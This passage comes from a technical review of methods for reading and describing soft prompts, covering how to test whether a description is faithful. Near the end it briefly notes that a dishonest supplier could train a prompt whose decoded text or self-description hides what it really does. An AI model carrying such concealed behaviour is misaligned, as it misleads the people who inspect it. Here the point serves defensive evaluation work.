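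### Using the translations as prompts

When given to the original Llama model as ordinary prompts, the general translator's descriptions achieved about 32% of the soft prompts' score (0.22 against 0.70), while InSPEcT's descriptions achieved 13%. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt that asked for a "best prediction of the output", compared with 47% of InSPEcT's.

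The 0.22 score depends on having examples of the task, because the researchers generated ten descriptions of each soft prompt, tried them on the training examples and kept the best. With a single description, the score was about 0.18. Most of the gap between 0.22 and 0.70 would remain even if every translation were perfect, because the true task instructions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks.

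The translations also worked on another company's model, GPT-4o mini. All the fluent prompts scored higher there, but InSPEcT's descriptions fell behind the generic prompt. However, the translator works with only one base model, so someone who uses a different one would have to train a new translator.

### A fluent description of the wrong task

The general translator also described prompts for seven classification datasets from outside its collection. For six of them, it named at least some of the true labels. The SST-5 prompt grades film reviews, but the translator produced clear instructions for sorting sentences into invitations to join a group, calls to retweet a tweet, and everything else. A reader could not tell from the wording that this description was wrong.

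The label translator output all five SST-5 labels, so the labels can be recovered from a soft prompt for that task. The general translator produced text about something else. Running both translators would at least have shown that their outputs disagreed.

Some of the better descriptions also contain invented details. The description for Subj, a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, gets both labels right but says that the texts are Amazon food reviews and that objective ones mention price or weight. The one for TREC tells the model to give the name of a city when the category is "location", which is a different task. A translator trained on several hundred sets of instructions has learned what instructions usually look like, and it can make up plausible details when it can't recover the real ones from the soft prompt.

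A more basic limit is that the training texts describe the task, not how the prompt solves it. If one soft prompt for SNLI compared the sentences properly and another relied on words such as "outside", both would be paired with the same instruction, so training would reward the translator for ignoring the difference. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator can't identify which features a prompt uses. They propose building training tasks out of smaller subtasks, such as counting negative words, and having the translator list them.

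### Two accounts of InSPEcT

The translator study reports much worse results for InSPEcT than its inventors do. On the label sets, InSPEcT found none of the correct labels. Its output for the musical instruments was "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which is one of the example tasks from the target prompt. The model seems to have copied the example without using the patched states. Users can catch this error by comparing the output with the examples.

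On the original five datasets, the replication came out much closer to the original account.

| Dataset | Labels found, translator | Labels found, InSPEcT | F1, translator | F1, InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 100% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| AGNews | 100% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 83% | 16% | 0.62 | 0.18 |

So InSPEcT can work, but not reliably on new prompts. Much of the difference may come from the choice of layers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 possible source layers and 32 possible target layers, which makes 1,024 pairs. The original paper doesn't say which pairs work best, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most produce nonsense. They searched all 1,024 for the five datasets. For the label sets, they had to use a single pair, which copied states from layer 27 back to the embedding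 layer, and they chose it using only a small part of the training data.

The search over layer pairs scored each result by its agreement with the correct description, which someone with an unknown prompt doesn't have. The search can also find matches by luck. If each uninformative layer pair had a 0.5% chance of producing text that contains both "positive" and "negative", and the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,024 such pairs would do so is 1 − 0.995^1024, or more than 99%. Running the same search on untrained prompts would show how much of the score is due to luck.

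The prompts were also trained differently. Each label-set prompt was trained on about 400 sentences at a learning rate of 0.0001. Ramati and colleagues used thousands of examples per task and learning rates at least eight times as high, which may have left clearer traces in the internal states. The label-set prompts did contain the information, since the translator could read it. But a method that fails on prompts trained with less data and a lower learning rate is hard to trust on a prompt whose training is unknown.

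### Asking while the prompt is at work

The simplest approach is to put the soft prompt into a question and ask the model what it means. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that this failed for the four arithmetic prompts whose nearest token was a musical symbol. The model wrote fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts when asked about the soft prompt alone. Its answers were much better when the question also contained a list of numbers in the format used for training. For example, when asked for the task behind an addition prompt followed by 53 and 93, the model replied with a question about the sum of the two numbers.

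The numbers give away part of the answer, since a model that sees 53 and 93 might guess addition without any soft prompt. The descriptions did tend to distinguish addition from multiplication, which the numbers alone couldn't do. But the results were uneven. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave exactly the right answer on 96% of new examples, yet when asked about it, the model usually described a task of continuing a sequence. (Prompts trained inside a sentence are easier to question directly, but that requires a change to the training.)

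The same researchers developed a fuller procedure, Soft2Hard, for soft prompts that help an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model find objects in images. Asking the model about the vectors failed again. Without an image, it treated them as the space character they were initialized from, and with an image, it listed object locations instead of explaining the vectors. So the researchers left the soft prompt in place and asked the model to describe the objects in each training image. They had it condense those descriptions into a single instruction, then gave that instruction to the model without the soft prompt.

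The control was the same procedure without a soft prompt at any stage. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), averaged over 20 datasets. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and places accurate boxes around them.

| Input to the model | mAP |
|---|---|
| Object names only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
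| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The instruction from Soft2Hard and the best automatic prompt search in the study both scored 12.5. But nearly all of the instruction's advantage over the plain object names came from describing the images, and the soft prompt added only 0.3 points. The soft prompt helped on ten datasets, by 1.9 points on average, and hurt on the other ten, by 1.4. This is about what we would expect if it made no consistent difference.

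The benefit was concentrated in aerial images (4.1 points) and documents (2.6 points), where the researchers say the unassisted model is weakest. Descriptions written with the soft prompt also seemed to mention finer details of the objects. Both are plausible signs of real information, but the soft prompts' scores varied by about 28% between training runs, and each of these two categories contains only two datasets. The 14.7 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each prompt's position using the test images. With a fixed position, the soft prompts averaged 14.2.

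Without the control, a score of 12.5 would have looked like strong evidence that the model had described its soft prompt. But the describing model had access to the training images, so it could write a useful instruction even if it got no information from the vectors. InSPEcT and the translator avoid this problem because they receive only the soft prompt.

The researchers also tested the written instructions on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The instructions scored 9.3 on average, slightly below the 9.9 that this model reached with object names alone. The raw vectors, loaded without retraining, scored 11.6 in this comparison (10.7 in another table of the same paper) and scored higher than the instructions on 18 of the 20 datasets. So for these two related models, the vectors transferred better than their description, although they still lost much of their original effect.

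### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the reader has besides the soft prompt.

| | InSPEcT | Translator | Soft2Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Read and overwrite internal states | Feed in vectors and fine-tune a copy | Feed in vectors |
| Data | A few example tasks, plus known prompts for choosing layers | Hundreds or thousands of soft prompts with known tasks | Inputs from the prompt's own task |
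| Cost | About 25 minutes per task for a full layer search | About three days for each base model | One description per input and a summary |

Kongsomjit and colleagues report these times for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single A100 graphics card. At 25 minutes per search, three days would cover about 170 tasks, so training a translator saves time only for someone with a large number of prompts for the same model. The researchers have released their translators, which saves most of that time for prompts trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of the three methods works with chat services that accept only text, although the finished descriptions can be used in any such service.

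InSPEcT is better than the translator for finding a shortcut in a single prompt, because only InSPEcT lets the user ask about features. If the training data is available, it is worth having a model describe it first, since that alone produced most of Soft2Hard's improvement. However, the description won't show which parts of the data the prompt encodes.

A soft prompt from an unknown supplier is the hardest case, because the recipient has no training data and no correct description to use in choosing InSPEcT's layers. They could train a few prompts on known tasks, find layer pairs that work for those, and apply several pairs to the unknown prompt, with different example tasks each time. A label that keeps appearing but is in none of the examples is more likely to come from the prompt.

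## Training a soft prompt so that it can be read

People who train their own soft prompts can change the training to make the result readable. Early methods made the prompt out of real tokens, which lowered its performance and usually still left it hard to read. A newer approach leaves the vectors unrestricted but trains them inside sentences.

### Keeping the prompt on real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced PEZ, a method that uses gradients to find a prompt made of ordinary tokens. It works as follows:

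1. Start with a continuous prompt *P* whose rows are the embeddings of sampled tokens.
2. Replace each row of *P* with the nearest token embedding, which gives a hard prompt *P*′.
3. Run the model on *P*′ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
4. Apply that gradient to *P* and leave *P*′ alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then output the tokens nearest to the final *P*.

The model processes only real tokens, while *P*, a continuous copy of the prompt, accumulates the gradient updates. Older methods kept no such copy and continued from the projected tokens after every step. Suppose there are two tokens, at 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves the prompt up by 0.2. If the prompt starts at 0 and the method projects after every step, the prompt moves to 0.2, returns to 0 and never gets any further. In PEZ, the copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1. Wen and colleagues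 took this idea from work on networks whose weights can take only a few values, where a continuous copy had already replaced rounding after every step.

The gradient at one token only predicts the effect of a small move, so the token chosen next may be worse. But in the final prompt, the model receives exactly the tokens people read, so a PEZ prompt can't do its task with vectors that merely lie near some unrelated text.

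The restriction to real tokens lowers accuracy considerably. The table shows results for ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large, alongside an ordinary soft prompt.

| Task | Template only | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 58.3% | 77.1% | 92.8% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | not reported | 87.7% | 94.7% |

On the two tasks with a baseline, PEZ improved on it by a little over half as much as the soft prompt did. The difference between the two methods was smaller when there was little training data. With three-token prompts and two examples per news topic, PEZ reached 70.9% and the soft prompt 74.9%.

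Readable prompts can also work on models other than the one they were trained on. A version of PEZ that also rewarded fluent text found prompts for SST-2 using GPT-2 Large, and these prompts raised the SST-2 accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a larger model from Meta, from 58.7% to 72.4%.

The prompts weren't coherent English. One for SST-2 read "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay". It contains words about films and opinions, but no instruction. The researchers had initialised it with the label words, and every token moved away from its starting value during training. They take this as a sign that training found the label "negative" again rather than kept it from initialisation.

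### What fluent prompts say

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, had already tried to make such prompts more natural. Their method, FluentPrompt, projects the prompt to real tokens after every step. It also adds random noise that shrinks over time, so that different runs produce different prompts. Its loss has two parts:

(1 − λ) × task loss + λ × (−log p(prompt)),

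where p(prompt) is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt as a piece of text. The best value of λ was 0.003.

They measured fluency by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. The table shows some of the five-token prompts they found for GPT-2 Large, with line breaks and stray closing quotation marks removed.

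| Task | Accuracy with no prompt | Prompt found | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.5% | Kubrick, "The Shining | 87.5% | 13.1 |
| SST-2 | 66.5% | disappointing. | 84.4% | 4.1 |
| Amazon | 75.8% | mascara | 82.2% | 47.1 |
| AGNews | 49.7% | netflix/genre/netflix | 71.1% | 281 |
| AGNews | 49.7% | pmwiki.php/main/Superhero | 65.0% | 2.4 |

These examples are more readable than the typical result. For ten-token prompts, the fluency term lowered the average log-perplexity from about 14 to about 10, which is still a perplexity of roughly 20,000 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by 1 to 11 points, so mild pressure towards fluency seems to have helped the search.

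Shi and colleagues then looked for properties that the effective prompts shared, and one was calibration. Without a prompt, a language model may favour one label word regardless of the input. To measure this bias, they gave the model each prompt with a neutral sentence, such as "This is a movie review", and computed the entropy of its label probabilities. The entropy is 0.33 if "positive" gets 0.9 and "negative" gets 0.1, and it reaches 0.69, the maximum for two labels, if both get 0.5. Prompts with higher entropy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon and 0.43 on AGNews.

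Shi and colleagues suggest that such negative words correct the model's existing bias towards positive answers, which may explain "disappointing". A reader who doesn't know how the model behaves without the word might think that it biases the model towards negative answers, so even a readable word can mislead.

The effective prompts were also on topic. The researchers had GPT-3 continue the ten best prompts for each task and counted the task-related words in the result. The SST-2 prompts averaged 23.4 such words, compared with 1.3 for random sentences from the Pile. A comparison with bad prompts from the same search would have been more informative, because random sentences can't be used to test whether good prompts are more on topic than bad ones. Better evidence comes from a version of FluentPrompt that used no labels and optimised only for calibration and relevance to the domain. It reached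 88.2% on SST-2, compared with 88.9% for the version trained with labels, but was about 8 points behind on AGNews.

None of the prompts stated the task. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-2 Large was never trained to follow instructions.

### Faithfulness and scrutability

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* requires a readable prompt to be faithful, meaning that its decoded text captures what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand that text. The paper proposes three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and their nearest tokens, the change in the model's outputs when those tokens replace the vectors, and the change in task performance. It measures scrutability by the perplexity of the decoded text under GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

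A hard prompt is perfectly faithful on all three measures, because its vectors are token embeddings. The researchers therefore tried to add scrutability to methods that produce hard prompts. For PEZ, they wrote down a combined objective,

task loss + λ × perplexity of the decoded text,

but they never ran it, because PEZ already failed without the extra term. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, with the smallest T5 model, the best soft prompts reached 62%. PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt.

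Those two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model always gave one answer with the soft prompts and always gave the other without them. The researchers present the decoded soft prompts as gibberish, but the word "yes" appears in them repeatedly. If the prompts simply made the model answer "yes", the decoded text included the word that explains their effect. This is a guess from the published scores and texts, and counting the model's answers would show whether it is right.

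The researchers tested the perplexity term with RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write hard prompts and rewards it for accuracy. The prompts were for DistilGPT2, a very small model, and the task was SST-2.

| Prompt length | Accuracy reward only | With a small perplexity term | Perplexity term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 71% | 50% |
| 15 tokens | 78% | 69% | 50% |

The small term reduced performance by 9 or 10 points and didn't make the prompts meaningful. The five-token prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The 15-token prompt became mostly repetitions of "Site", "Manager" and "State". Repetition lowers perplexity because a word that has just appeared several times is easy to predict.

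On a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in a different style, the term lowered the content score by only about 10%. Individual words became more ordinary, but the prompts as a whole were only somewhat more interpretable. When the term had a larger weight, training improved perplexity but made no progress on the task.

The researchers conclude that readability and performance fundamentally trade off, but they also doubt that perplexity is a good measure of readability. FluentPrompt's results support that doubt, since its web-address fragment about superheroes had a perplexity of 2.4, far lower than that of a well-known film's title. Those results also count against a fundamental trade-off, because a lightly weighted fluency term raised accuracy. A more cautious conclusion is that pushing hard for low perplexity makes prompts for small models perform worse without making them readable.

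### Readability as a prior

A newer test suggests that unreadable text wasn't only a problem with GPT-2. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) used PEZ on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to find questions that would produce a given answer. When the original question was about the winner of a Formula 1 race, PEZ found "Shaunned Temple championships tyres gearbox Sebastian Václav Adams".

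They explain such results in Bayesian terms. For an answer *a*, the probability of a question *q* is

P(*q* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *q*) × P(*q*).

A search that only maximises P(*a* | *q*) doesn't account for how likely anyone is to write *q*. Far more strings are unnatural than natural, so the search usually produces gibberish. Taking logarithms turns P(*q*) into a fluency term much like the one in FluentPrompt.

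The formula also suggests why the fluency term loses influence on a large dataset. With *N* training examples, there are *N* task terms but still only one fluency term, so in a loss averaged over examples its weight relative to the task is 1/*N*. FluentPrompt's weight of 0.003 would be about right for 330 examples, but for 10,000 the weight would be 0.0001.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample questions instead of looking for a single best one. They start from a question written by a second model, trained to generate text backwards from the answer. They then propose small edits and accept or reject each one according to how it changes P(*a* | *q*) × P(*q*). A language model used as a judge picked the sampled question as the best fit for the answer in 329 of 371 cases. That comparison gave sampling an advantage, because the other methods started from random tokens. When the other methods started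 from the same model-written questions, one optimiser with a fluency term came fairly close to sampling on fluency and confidence in the answer.

The sampled questions were readable but often differed from the originals. For the Formula 1 question, the sampler produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". The method recovers a plausible question for one answer, and the researchers haven't applied it to the behaviour of a trained soft prompt.

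Some work uses "interpretable" in a sense that doesn't involve words. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, describe a soft prompt by the shape its vectors form in space, and add a loss that favours evenly spaced vectors with few redundant loops. They report strong correlations between such measures and accuracy during training. This may help with monitoring or speeding up training, but it doesn't show what the prompt makes the model do.

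### Training inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an April 2026 post on a personal website, drops the requirement that the vectors match real tokens. The researcher trained prompts of four vectors for Gemma 3 4B to reproduce the effect of a written instruction such as "Be concise." Training adjusted the vectors until the model's next-token probabilities with the soft prompt were similar to those with the instruction. The score is the share of the KL divergence between the model with the instruction and the model without it that the soft prompt removes.

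In the ordinary setup, the soft prompt stood in front of the user's message. In the other, it filled the blank in a short sentence. Each training step used one of five frames:

- "Be ___."
- "Act ___."
- "Please ___."
- "You should ___."
- "___."

Since the same vectors had to work in every frame, they couldn't depend on the wording of any one of them.

For the conciseness target, the unframed prompt, placed in front of the message, closed 97% of the gap, and the framed prompt closed 99%. The researcher then asked the model what each prompt meant. For the unframed prompt, one answer mentioned summarising the instruction "in a concise way", another was "Rewrite.", and another guessed that it meant "Continue the text". For the framed prompt, the answers included "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise."

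A second pair of prompts made the model reply in Spanish. When asked about the unframed prompt, the model wrote in Spanish about the instruction at the start of the message. The prompt changed how the model wrote everything, including its description of the prompt. When asked about the framed prompt, the model answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish."

The researcher suggests that a prompt in front of the message influences the text generally, while a framed prompt fills a blank in a sentence, as a word or phrase would. The model was trained on many words and phrases used this way, so it can refer to what fills the blank without acting on it.

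### What sparse autoencoders found

The researcher also compared the model's internal states using sparse autoencoders, which represent each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In an example from *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), an earlier summary of the same project, the word "dream" activates features related to sleep and to verbs.

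For the conciseness prompt, framing reduced the reconstruction error most in layer 17, near the middle of the network. The researcher also identified the features that the teacher's written instruction activated in that layer, and counted how many of them each soft prompt activated. The third row is for a steered target, which has no written instruction.

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared, in front of message | Shared, framed |
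|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Reply in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Steered literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

For conciseness, the features shared by the unframed prompt were mostly detectors for anomalies and noise. Those shared by the framed prompt included features labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity".

The framed conciseness prompt shared only 7% of the written instruction's internal features, and the Spanish one 13%, although the post concludes that framing recovers these features. A description can apparently be right even when most of the internal pattern is different. Some of the shared features may come from the frame, because one feature that appeared for every framed prompt responds to command verbs in a user's message, and the frames are commands. Putting an unrelated word in the same frames, as in "Be purple.", would show how much overlap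 the frame produces by itself.

The Spanish results also complicate the researcher's explanation that the model can describe framed prompts because their internal states resemble those of natural text. The unframed Spanish prompt had much more normal states than the unframed conciseness prompt, yet the model still couldn't describe it in English. Unusual states may make description harder, but the more obvious problem here was that the prompt affected the description. In the earlier summary, by contrast, a Spanish prompt activates "little to nothing", and it isn't clear whether the two texts describe the same trained prompt.

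### A behaviour without a written instruction

Two of the targets began as written instructions, so each had a correct description. For the third, the researcher used a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal states while it runs. The vector pushed the model away from its usual assistant role and towards dramatic, literary narration. When asked to describe a perfect morning, the steered model wrote about damp and sea-slate instead of listing pleasant things.

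The unframed prompt closed 76% of the gap to the steered model, and the framed prompt closed 66%. Descriptions of the unframed prompt were mixed with narration in the same style, while those of the framed prompt were short commands. One was to imitate the novelist J.G. Ballard, and another was to use a brooding narrator with a strong sense of self. The other two referred to someone called "Iaeb Jagthos" and to a "Bijagalese windjammer", both of which seem to be made up.

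The earlier summary quotes another answer, "respond in the style of William S. Burroughs", which the later post leaves out. The answers all describe a dark literary voice but differ on whose it is. The researcher treats them as complementary descriptions of one behaviour. The model could also have detected "unusual literary character" and guessed a name.

The features offer some support for the idea of a character. A proper-noun feature rose from 15th to 4th among the prompt's active features when the researcher used frames, and a feature for literary self-reference appeared only in the framed version. However, neither prompt contained the steering vector's strongest features, which respond to words such as "hypnotic" and "decadent". The steering vector also lacked the literary self-reference feature, so the description may partly describe something the framed prompt added.

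The rise in shared features from 21 to 73 is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes mainly from the framed prompt having more active features. All 21 of the unframed prompt's active features were shared with the steering vector, compared with 73 of the framed prompt's 92.

The post doesn't report how much of the behaviour the model reproduces when given "Emulate J.G. Ballard." as an ordinary prompt. That test matters most for this target because it has no original instruction to compare the description with.

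### The price of readability

The table gives the share of an improvement that was lost when researchers made the prompt more readable. For the classification tasks, the improvement is measured against the template alone or against guessing. These losses are only roughly comparable because the methods used different tasks and measures.

| Method and target | Improvement lost |
|---|---|
| PEZ, SST-2 | 42% |
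| PEZ, AGNews | 46% |
| RLPrompt with perplexity term, SST-2 | 32% |
| Sentence frames, conciseness | none |
| Sentence frames, literary style | 13% |

The RLPrompt figure understates the full loss in performance because the comparison is with another hard prompt, which is already limited to real tokens. The translator that Kongsomjit and colleagues trained lost about 68% of the soft prompts' performance, but the original soft prompts can still be used after translation.

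Training with frames probably lowers task performance less than PEZ does, because frames don't restrict the vectors directly. PEZ must choose the vector at each position from about 50,000 token embeddings. A framed prompt can use any vectors that work in all the frames, and they don't have to be near a word because the reading comes from the model's own answer.

Performance did not fall for conciseness, which is also what we should expect given how the researcher chose the target. The embedding of "concise" in the frame "Be ___." would reproduce the teacher's instruction almost exactly, so a good framed solution was certain to exist. The literary style had no such guarantee, and performance on it fell by ten points. That drop comes from a single target, so it is weak evidence of how much performance usually falls for behaviours that are hard to put into words.

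Evidence from image models suggests that the text around a soft prompt affects what its vectors learn. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes soft prompts for finding objects in pictures. The trained vectors came to resemble image patches of the object only when the researchers removed its name from the question. The vectors seem to have supplied what the rest of the input lacked. The experiments also suggest that putting a soft prompt in the middle of its context doesn't have to hurt performance. Vectors placed between the image and the question scored higher on average than vectors placed at the start of the input (12.4 versus 9.6), although scores varied a lot between training runs.

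The same paper's experiment on describing arithmetic prompts changed the question but not the training, so it doesn't replicate the result on frames. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The most similar work is on neologism learning, which trains a new word's embedding in ordinary sentences and then has the model explain the word, as in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. The researcher who ran the framing study thinks those sentences also work as frames.

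So far, the evidence for frames comes from one small model and three targets. The earlier summary mentions a fourth target (giving wrong answers) but reports no numbers for it. It also isn't clear which part of the method matters. Unlike the unframed prompts, the framed ones had words around them, were part of a command and appeared in five different contexts during training. Training with a single frame, or with five frames that aren't commands, would help separate the effects of these differences.

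Frames also don't protect against a dishonest supplier. Someone can train a prompt to do one task while decoding to text about another, and a supplier could similarly train a framed prompt to make the model describe the prompt falsely. A recipient might get around this by using the suspicious prompt as the teacher and training a new framed prompt to imitate it. The steering experiment suggests that this could work, since its teacher wasn't a written instruction either. But the new prompt would learn only from the inputs the recipient chose, so it and its description could both miss a behaviour that appears on rare inputs.

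## Testing whether a description is true of the prompt

A description of a soft prompt is a claim about what the vectors make a model do, so anyone with the prompt and the model can check it. The tests below work for any description, whether it came from a nearest-token lookup, a translator or the model's own answers. Each test catches a different error, and some require things the reader may not have, such as the training data.

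### Putting the description in the prompt's place

The substitution test replaces the vectors with the description and measures how much of their effect remains. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this plug-in evaluation in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). The test detects fluent descriptions that don't produce the behaviour, including descriptions of the wrong task.

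The inputs should have played no part in training the prompt or writing the description. The tester runs the frozen model on each input with the soft prompt, then with the description in the same position, and then with a generic prompt that says nothing about the task. Everything else stays the same. The score is

recovery = (description − generic) / (soft prompt − generic).

Dividing the description's score by the soft prompt's is simpler, but it credits the description with what the model can do without any information about the task. The table compares the two measures for the translator's descriptions and for three descriptions that Ramati and colleagues gave back to their model as ordinary prompts.

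| Description of | Generic | Description | Soft prompt | Simple ratio | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks (translator) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 32% | 21% |
| SST-2 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 83% | 63% |
| Subj | 50% | 62% | 96% | 65% | 26% |
| AGNews | 25% | 8.4% | 95% | 9% | −24% |

For the three classification tasks, the generic score is the accuracy of random guessing. For the translator, the generic score of 0.09 is an upper estimate, because the generic prompt seems to have done no better than InSPEcT's descriptions, which scored about 0.09. If the true generic score were 0.05, recovery would be 26%.

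Random guessing would achieve most of the Subj description's 62%, so the simple ratio overstates how well the description works. The AGNews description did worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the answer format. To distinguish missing content from a missing answer format, the tester can count the allowed label with the highest probability as the model's answer. If recovery then rises sharply, the description had the right topics and lacked only the instruction to pick one. Both recovery figures are worth reporting, since making the model answer in the right format is part of what the soft prompt does.

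The result also depends on the choice of ceiling. Hewitt and colleagues use the training examples as the ceiling instead of the learned vector. On their long-answer target, the description closed only 39% of the gap to that ceiling, which looks weak, but the vector closed only 36%.

### What a true instruction would score

Even the correct description might not recover much more than 21%. In the translator study, the true instructions scored 0.236, a recovery of only 24%. When the researchers had a language model reword each instruction without changing its meaning, a randomly chosen rewording scored 0.269, or 29%. So rewording alone made more difference than the gap between the translator's descriptions and the true instructions. This comparison is rough because the translator's score comes from a different set of tasks.

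A soft prompt trained on several hundred examples can learn things that its task instruction leaves out. The score here measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it helps to learn the usual length and phrasing of the answers, which the person who wrote the instruction may not have thought about.

It is therefore useful to calculate a second figure with the true instruction as the ceiling:

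(0.22 − 0.09) / (0.236 − 0.09) = 89%.

On this measure, the translator's descriptions did nearly as well as the real instructions. The 21% estimates how much of the soft prompt's effect the descriptions reproduce, and the 89% estimates how close they come to the effect of an accurate instruction. The first figure is needed for deciding whether a description can replace the prompt, while the second is more useful for judging whether the translator identified the task.

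A description can score high on the second measure without being correct. About a quarter of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the true instruction for the same task, and some of those may have been vaguer or partly wrong but better suited to the model.

When the true instruction behind a soft prompt is unknown, testers can estimate how much of the prompt's effect an accurate description would recover. To do this, they train soft prompts on a few known tasks and measure how much of their effect the known instructions recover. If accurate instructions usually recover about a quarter of the effect, a description that recovers a fifth could still be accurate.

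### Keeping the best of ten

Scoring the translator on a single description (0.18) instead of the best of ten (0.22) lowers recovery from 21% to 15% and the share of the true instruction's gain from 89% to 62%.

Picking the best of several descriptions can inflate its reported score if the tester uses the same examples to pick it and to score it. The winning score then partly reflects luck. Suppose ten descriptions all have a true score of 0.18, and scores measured on a small set of examples are typically off by 0.04. The best of the ten will then score about 0.24 on average, although it is no better than the others.

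The translator study avoided this by reporting results on separate test examples. But the researchers chose among the ten descriptions using correct answers from the task, which the translator was never given, so part of the improvement came from those answers and not from the vectors. When no new description beat the first one, they also sampled again with more randomness. This is a sensible way to get a good prompt, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much information the translator extracted from the vectors.

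Such effects can be surprisingly large. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the researchers used a handful of held-out images to choose training settings for soft prompts on Gemma-4-12B. The chosen settings beat the comparison by an average of 11.0 points on those images, but beat the model without a soft prompt by only 0.8 on the test images and did worse than it on three of eight datasets. Any choice based on a few examples, including the choice of a description, carries the same risk.

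For a fair comparison, a tester who keeps the best of ten descriptions of the real prompt should also give the controls ten attempts and select among them in the same way.

### Descriptions from the wrong prompt

A describing method can produce plausible text without reading anything from the vectors. To find out how often it does, the tester runs the same method on things that shouldn't yield a correct description:

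- An untrained prompt, with the same length and starting values, shows what the method writes by default. This exposes words left over from initialisation and tasks copied from the examples in the question.
- A prompt trained on another task shows what the method writes about any trained prompt. If it mentions sentiment for a news prompt too, "sentiment" is poor evidence about a film-review prompt.
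- No prompt at all shows what the describing model can work out from the rest of its input. This was the control that accounted for most of Soft2Hard's improvement.

The other-task control's score can replace the generic prompt's score in the recovery formula. Suppose descriptions of other prompts scored 0.15 in the translator's experiment, perhaps because any clear instruction helps a little. Recovery would then be (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15), or 13%. The 0.15 is invented because the study compared its descriptions with a generic prompt, not with descriptions of other prompts.

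Another test using the same material is to shuffle ten descriptions and have someone match them to the ten tasks. Random matching gets one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. The test is harder and more informative when the tasks are closely related. One recovered word is enough to tell a film-review prompt from a news prompt, but the descriptions must be detailed to distinguish two prompts that grade film reviews in different ways.

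*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applied this reasoning to methods that describe a model's internal states. In the experiments it examines, a target model processes a text, and a second model, the verbalizer, answers questions about the target's states. The study tested whether the verbalizer could answer just as well from the text alone. It covered Patchscopes and LIT, a method that trains the verbalizer to read another model's states. For some tasks, the descriptions seemed to contain nothing the verbalizer couldn't get from the text.

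The study also varied which model wrote the descriptions. If answering a question requires knowledge of the target model, a different model without access to the target's states should do worse on it. If that model does just as well, even accurate answers to the question don't show whether a model read the target's states or guessed.

For soft prompts, this problem mainly affects methods that show the describing model inputs from the task, such as the lists of numbers used with the arithmetic prompts. InSPEcT and the translator don't show the model any such inputs.

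### Training the prompt again

A tester can't tell from one prompt and one description which parts of the description are accidental. If the training data is available, the tester can train several prompts for the same task from different starting points and describe each one several times. If descriptions of the same prompt disagree, the description method is unstable. If descriptions of each prompt agree but differ from those of the other prompts, training has probably produced different prompts.

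*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* made the equivalent comparison for performance. The researchers trained each prompt from three random seeds, then tested one of the trained prompts three times. On a dataset of lacrosse images, nearly all of the variation came from training. The three trained prompts scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2, while repeated tests of the first differed by only about 0.1.

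These scores also show that recovery is not always meaningful. Without a soft prompt, the model scored 14.2 on the lacrosse images. A description that scored 17.0 would recover 28% of the first prompt's improvement. The other two prompts did worse than no prompt, so there is no improvement to recover and the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Recovery is only worth calculating when the soft prompt's advantage is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. With several seeds, it is safer to average the scores before calculating a single ratio, because one tiny denominator can dominate an average of ratios.

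A statement that recurs across seeds is more likely to be about the task than about one run. It could also be an artifact of the describing method, so the controls from other prompts are still necessary. A statement that appears only once may still be true if one prompt learned a shortcut that the others didn't. Someone who receives a prompt as a finished file usually can't run this test, but repeated descriptions of that file will still show how stable the method is.

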